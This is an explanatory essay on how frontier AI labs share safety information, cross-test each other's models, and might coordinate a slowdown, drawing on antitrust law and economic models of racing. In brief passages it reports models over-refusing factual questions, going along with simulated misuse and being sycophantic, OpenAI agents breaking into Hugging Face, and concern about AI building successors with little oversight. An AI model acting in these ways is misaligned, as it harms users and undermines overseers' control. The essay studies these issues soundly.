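The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, "enhanced safety protocols" and information about security flaws. The Forum also used what members shared to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to test sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier labs.

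The only evidence for these exchanges is the Forum's own account. In its updates, the Forum doesn't disclose how many reports members exchanged, which companies contributed or which flaws anyone fixed. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but not the number of reports. The Antarctic seismic library published how many kilometres of data each country owed, and the Forum could publish how many reports each member has filed. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or some mostly read what the others send.

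### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Each ran its in-house safety tests through the other's developer API, and each relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both companies published their results in August.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in its tests for invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to go along with simulated misuse, but judged o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models. Except for o3, the models from both companies were sometimes too eager to agree with the user.

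A company can miss faults like these in its own models because the people who design its tests also know what it trained for. The exercise also avoided the awkwardness that reportedly kept Google DeepMind from publishing flaws in OpenAI's models, because companies that agree to examine each other's models and publish together can hardly accuse each other of an attack.

The exchange gave away very little because both companies tested only models that were already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have stuck to released models for fear of regulators. Commercial caution would explain it equally well, since a lab that tests a rival's unreleased model learns months early what it will have to compete with. The limitation matters because a test before release can still change what the public gets.

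It is unclear whether the exercise has become a regular practice. Felstead's March 2026 article gives the 2025 exercise as its only example of such testing.

### Sharing that protects a lead

In April 2026 it emerged that the labs were exchanging information of much greater commercial value. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation, or copying a model through its outputs. They wanted to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models in breach of the American companies' terms of service. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the American companies saw the copies as a possible threat to national security, while Chinese state media saw the cooperation as a sign of American anxiety about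 China's progress.

Suppose a customer opens hundreds of accounts and asks a model for worked solutions to thousands of maths problems. If OpenAI spots this and tells Anthropic what the accounts have in common, Anthropic can block the same customer before it collects many solutions. Both companies keep their lead over the customer, and neither learns how the other trains its models. Sharing the information protects the lab's own lead, so even a lab that cared nothing about safety would want to do it.

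This exchange also has a safety argument, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the exchange serves the labs' commercial interests too, so it is poor evidence of what they would do if safety cost them money. It resembles SEMATECH, whose members cooperated most easily against a common rival. It does show that companies competing for the same customers can use the channel when they all benefit.

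### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Antitrust law may be another reason the labs share so little. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

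Felstead thinks many safety collaborations would survive that test, but a company's lawyers can't be sure in advance. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. Even a weak case can deter sharing if the possible loss is large enough. In the invented example from the start, sharing a warning about safeguards is worth $150 million to the lab, and a 1 percent chance of losing $15 billion in court would cancel that gain.

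Existing law offers some antitrust protection. The law that helped SEMATECH's founders, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, also puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a well-drafted agreement to share alignment methods could probably qualify. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law.

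A joint pause is the hardest case. If labs agreed to stop training a certain kind of model whenever one of them found a dangerous ability, a court might see competitors agreeing to restrict output, which the research act expressly leaves unprotected. Felstead points out that even OpenAI's charter could cause legal trouble. In it, the company promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that gets close to artificial general intelligence first. Stopping alone might count as OpenAI's own decision, but helping would presumably require an agreement with the competitor.

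Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could amend the research act to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output after labs find a specific danger.
- It could create an exemption for AI risks, like the one for cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could bring back their guidelines for cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.
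- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they start.

In 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Claims Journal reported in mid-September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. The exemption might cover some alignment methods, depending on how courts read "loss of control". The provision about China largely overlaps with the exchange on distillation.

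OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. This doesn't necessarily contradict Felstead, because Lehane was talking about safety cooperation in general, and the serious legal doubts concern joint limits on development, such as a pact to slow down. Common tests and incident reports look fairly safe under the rule of reason.

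Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle to sharing alignment methods than the commercial loss. An exemption would remove the lawyers' objection, but a lab that shared the invented training recipe would still lose a lead worth $500 million. Labs also published such methods freely until 2022, when the Sherman Act was already in force, and publishing a paper doesn't require an agreement with a competitor.

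### From a petition to a standards body

During 2026 people inside the labs began to argue that sharing warnings was not enough and that the industry might have to slow down together. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors with little human oversight. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

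On 28 July, a week after that disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories named by Fortune (2026) included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause.

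Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In its own statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it believed that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The employees wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down alone.

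On 12 September, Amodei made a stronger appeal in an essay urging the industry to restrain development of the most advanced systems so that researchers would have time to understand the dangers. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called predictions of such dangers irresponsible.

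Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic and Google about creating an organisation to test the most powerful models before release, an idea Hassabis had proposed in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testing would need expensive computing power and highly paid staff. The proposal was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision.

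The labs originally wanted federal oversight for their body too, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that by late September they had decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

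Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would decide how labs should test models before release, how they should report safety incidents and how outside auditors can qualify. Its reported remit does not include exchanging research. It could still affect research indirectly, since a lab that has to pass a common test gains from knowing how others passed it. But a lab whose model passes easily while its rivals struggle has a commercial reason not to tell them how.

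The companies had not explained how the authority would enforce its standards. Their target date had not yet arrived at the beginning of December 2026, so the authority is best treated as a plan.

The first agreement was a voluntary accord with the government, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

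As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They could also discuss alignment methods at these meetings, but the accord doesn't require them to share any.

### Objections from outside the group

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect.

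The worry is reasonable even if the three labs mean well. If the authority required every frontier model to pass tests that cost $20 million, a lab with revenue in the tens of billions would hardly notice, but a small competitor might have to give up a product. The large labs would also help choose what the tests measure, and would think first of dangers they already know how to prevent. Cohere has its own interest in weaker rules, but that doesn't answer the objection. Giving outside members real votes and charging larger companies higher fees would address part of it.

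Standards built around monitoring and quick repairs would be hard for developers of open-weight models to meet. Anyone can download these models, so their developers can't fix or withdraw them when someone reports a flaw, as a company that runs its model on its own computers can. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open-weight models published a letter appealing to a long tradition of learning from existing technology and improving on it. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days later, the company published its own position. It denied ever having called for a ban on open weights but asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

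Bad actors can also learn from shared warnings, which is a reason to keep the group small. But a developer outside the Forum may be running a model with a flaw that members have just fixed, and an accident there could harm everyone, including the members. The Forum's plan to bring in other frontier labs would extend the warnings to more developers, though it would still leave out most open-source developers.

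### When two firms slow down by themselves

The calls for restraint raise the question of whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down together. Some critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, had warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore looked for conditions under which two firms would slow down without government intervention.

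In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, representing what researchers know about controlling AI, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' full speed. There is no risk if the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

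The outcome depends on two cut-offs:

pacing can last if λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

racing cannot last if λ > (1 − g) × α

Here λ is the constant rate of disaster from racing. Safety progresses at a fraction g of the firms' full speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. "Pacing" means keeping level with the safety threshold.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, racing is so profitable that no pact can hold. If it is above 1, a firm would rather slow down at times even if its rival never does, so all-out racing breaks down. Between the cut-offs, at 0.9 for instance, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

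The table shows the value of a firm's future profits in the example, relative to its current rate of profit, at a discount rate of 3. The last row applies the formula for hidden research to the same numbers.

| What the firms do | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both keep pace with safety | 0.400 |
| Both race | 0.345 |
| The leader slows down but its rival keeps racing | 0.340 |
| One races and its rival never finds out | 0.417 |

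In the first three rows, a firm earns most by pacing if it can see that its rival is pacing and knows the rival would respond to any cheating by racing. Two firms that are racing could therefore both stop if each trusted the other to stop too. Axios described the labs' situation less hopefully, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Secrecy turns the pact into a real prisoner's dilemma. A lab can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and its rivals may not know the model exists. In the extreme case in the last row, a firm that cheats earns 0.417, more than it gets by keeping its word. With shorter delays, the pact holds only if the rival discovers the cheating soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR watch their internal research. On this account,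 knowing how far each lab has progressed may do more to sustain restraint than knowing its methods.

Faster safety progress also helps the firms keep the pact, because they give up less profit by staying safe when the threshold rises quickly. If g in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the constant danger of racing stays at 0.9, the upper cut-off falls to 0.5 and racing can no longer last. This suggests that labs could benefit commercially from sharing alignment methods, since those that solve safety problems sooner can release better models without breaking the pact.

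But the last step goes beyond the model, in which safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Neither firm does safety research, so neither has a finding to share or hide. The model also has only two firms. A pact between six would have more members to watch and a greater chance that one cheats. Perhaps the most worrying assumption is that both firms know how dangerous racing is. Companies that mistook a danger of 0.9 for one of 0.4 would race and think it sensible.

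### If every finding reached every lab

Gan considers a more radical way to stop the race, complete openness. Gan's model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. The first lab to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three.

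A lab slows down by another month only if the delay reduces danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is how much value a lab loses for each month it finishes later. κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake.

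With three labs, the first part of the formula is 3r, or 0.75 percent a month, because one lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would. The contest adds 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. A racing lab would therefore refuse a month's delay that would cut the total danger by 5 percent. Under a common rule, the threshold is only 0.25 percent, so the industry as a whole would welcome the extra month.

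If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from the same knowledge, and a lab that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. It can't win the prize by working faster, and it faces all the extra danger its research creates. Its hurdle drops to 0.25 percent, the same as under the common rule.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Time to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
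|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs act alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures don't establish that openness would cut risk from 75 to 6 percent, because Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and chose other settings to match it. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 percent, but the contest accounts for less of the difference. Gan's model also allows a company to devote less than a thousandth of its computing power to improving its AI, which is hard to imagine. The model allows this partly because it ignores what labs earn from customers along the way, which gives a real lab another reason to improve its products.

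The White House accord does little in this model, because each lab still chooses its own speed. If audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The labs would also move computing power from serving customers to capability research, since faster research had become safer. The same safety effort under a common speed limit would cut the risk to about 4 percent.

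Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about how better safety research affects a race. In Gan's model, it makes speed less dangerous, so labs go faster and lose part of the safety benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the level of capability below which there is no danger, so labs give up less by staying below it. The disagreement matters for labs deciding whether to pool alignment methods. If researchers can identify a level of capability that is safe for now, pooling may help labs agree to stay below it. If every step forward carries some risk, labs may use part of any safety improvement to move faster, although the overall risk still falls.

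Gan's result about publication concerns capability findings, so it doesn't show that labs would slow down if they shared only safety research. They would still compete on everything else. Sharing a method that improves both safety and capability would reduce the danger and remove one way to get ahead, but one method is a small part of a lab's lead. Late or partial publication would also leave labs with some reason to race. A lab that published alone would help its rivals, so full openness depends on the same kind of binding agreement as a common limit on the speed of development.
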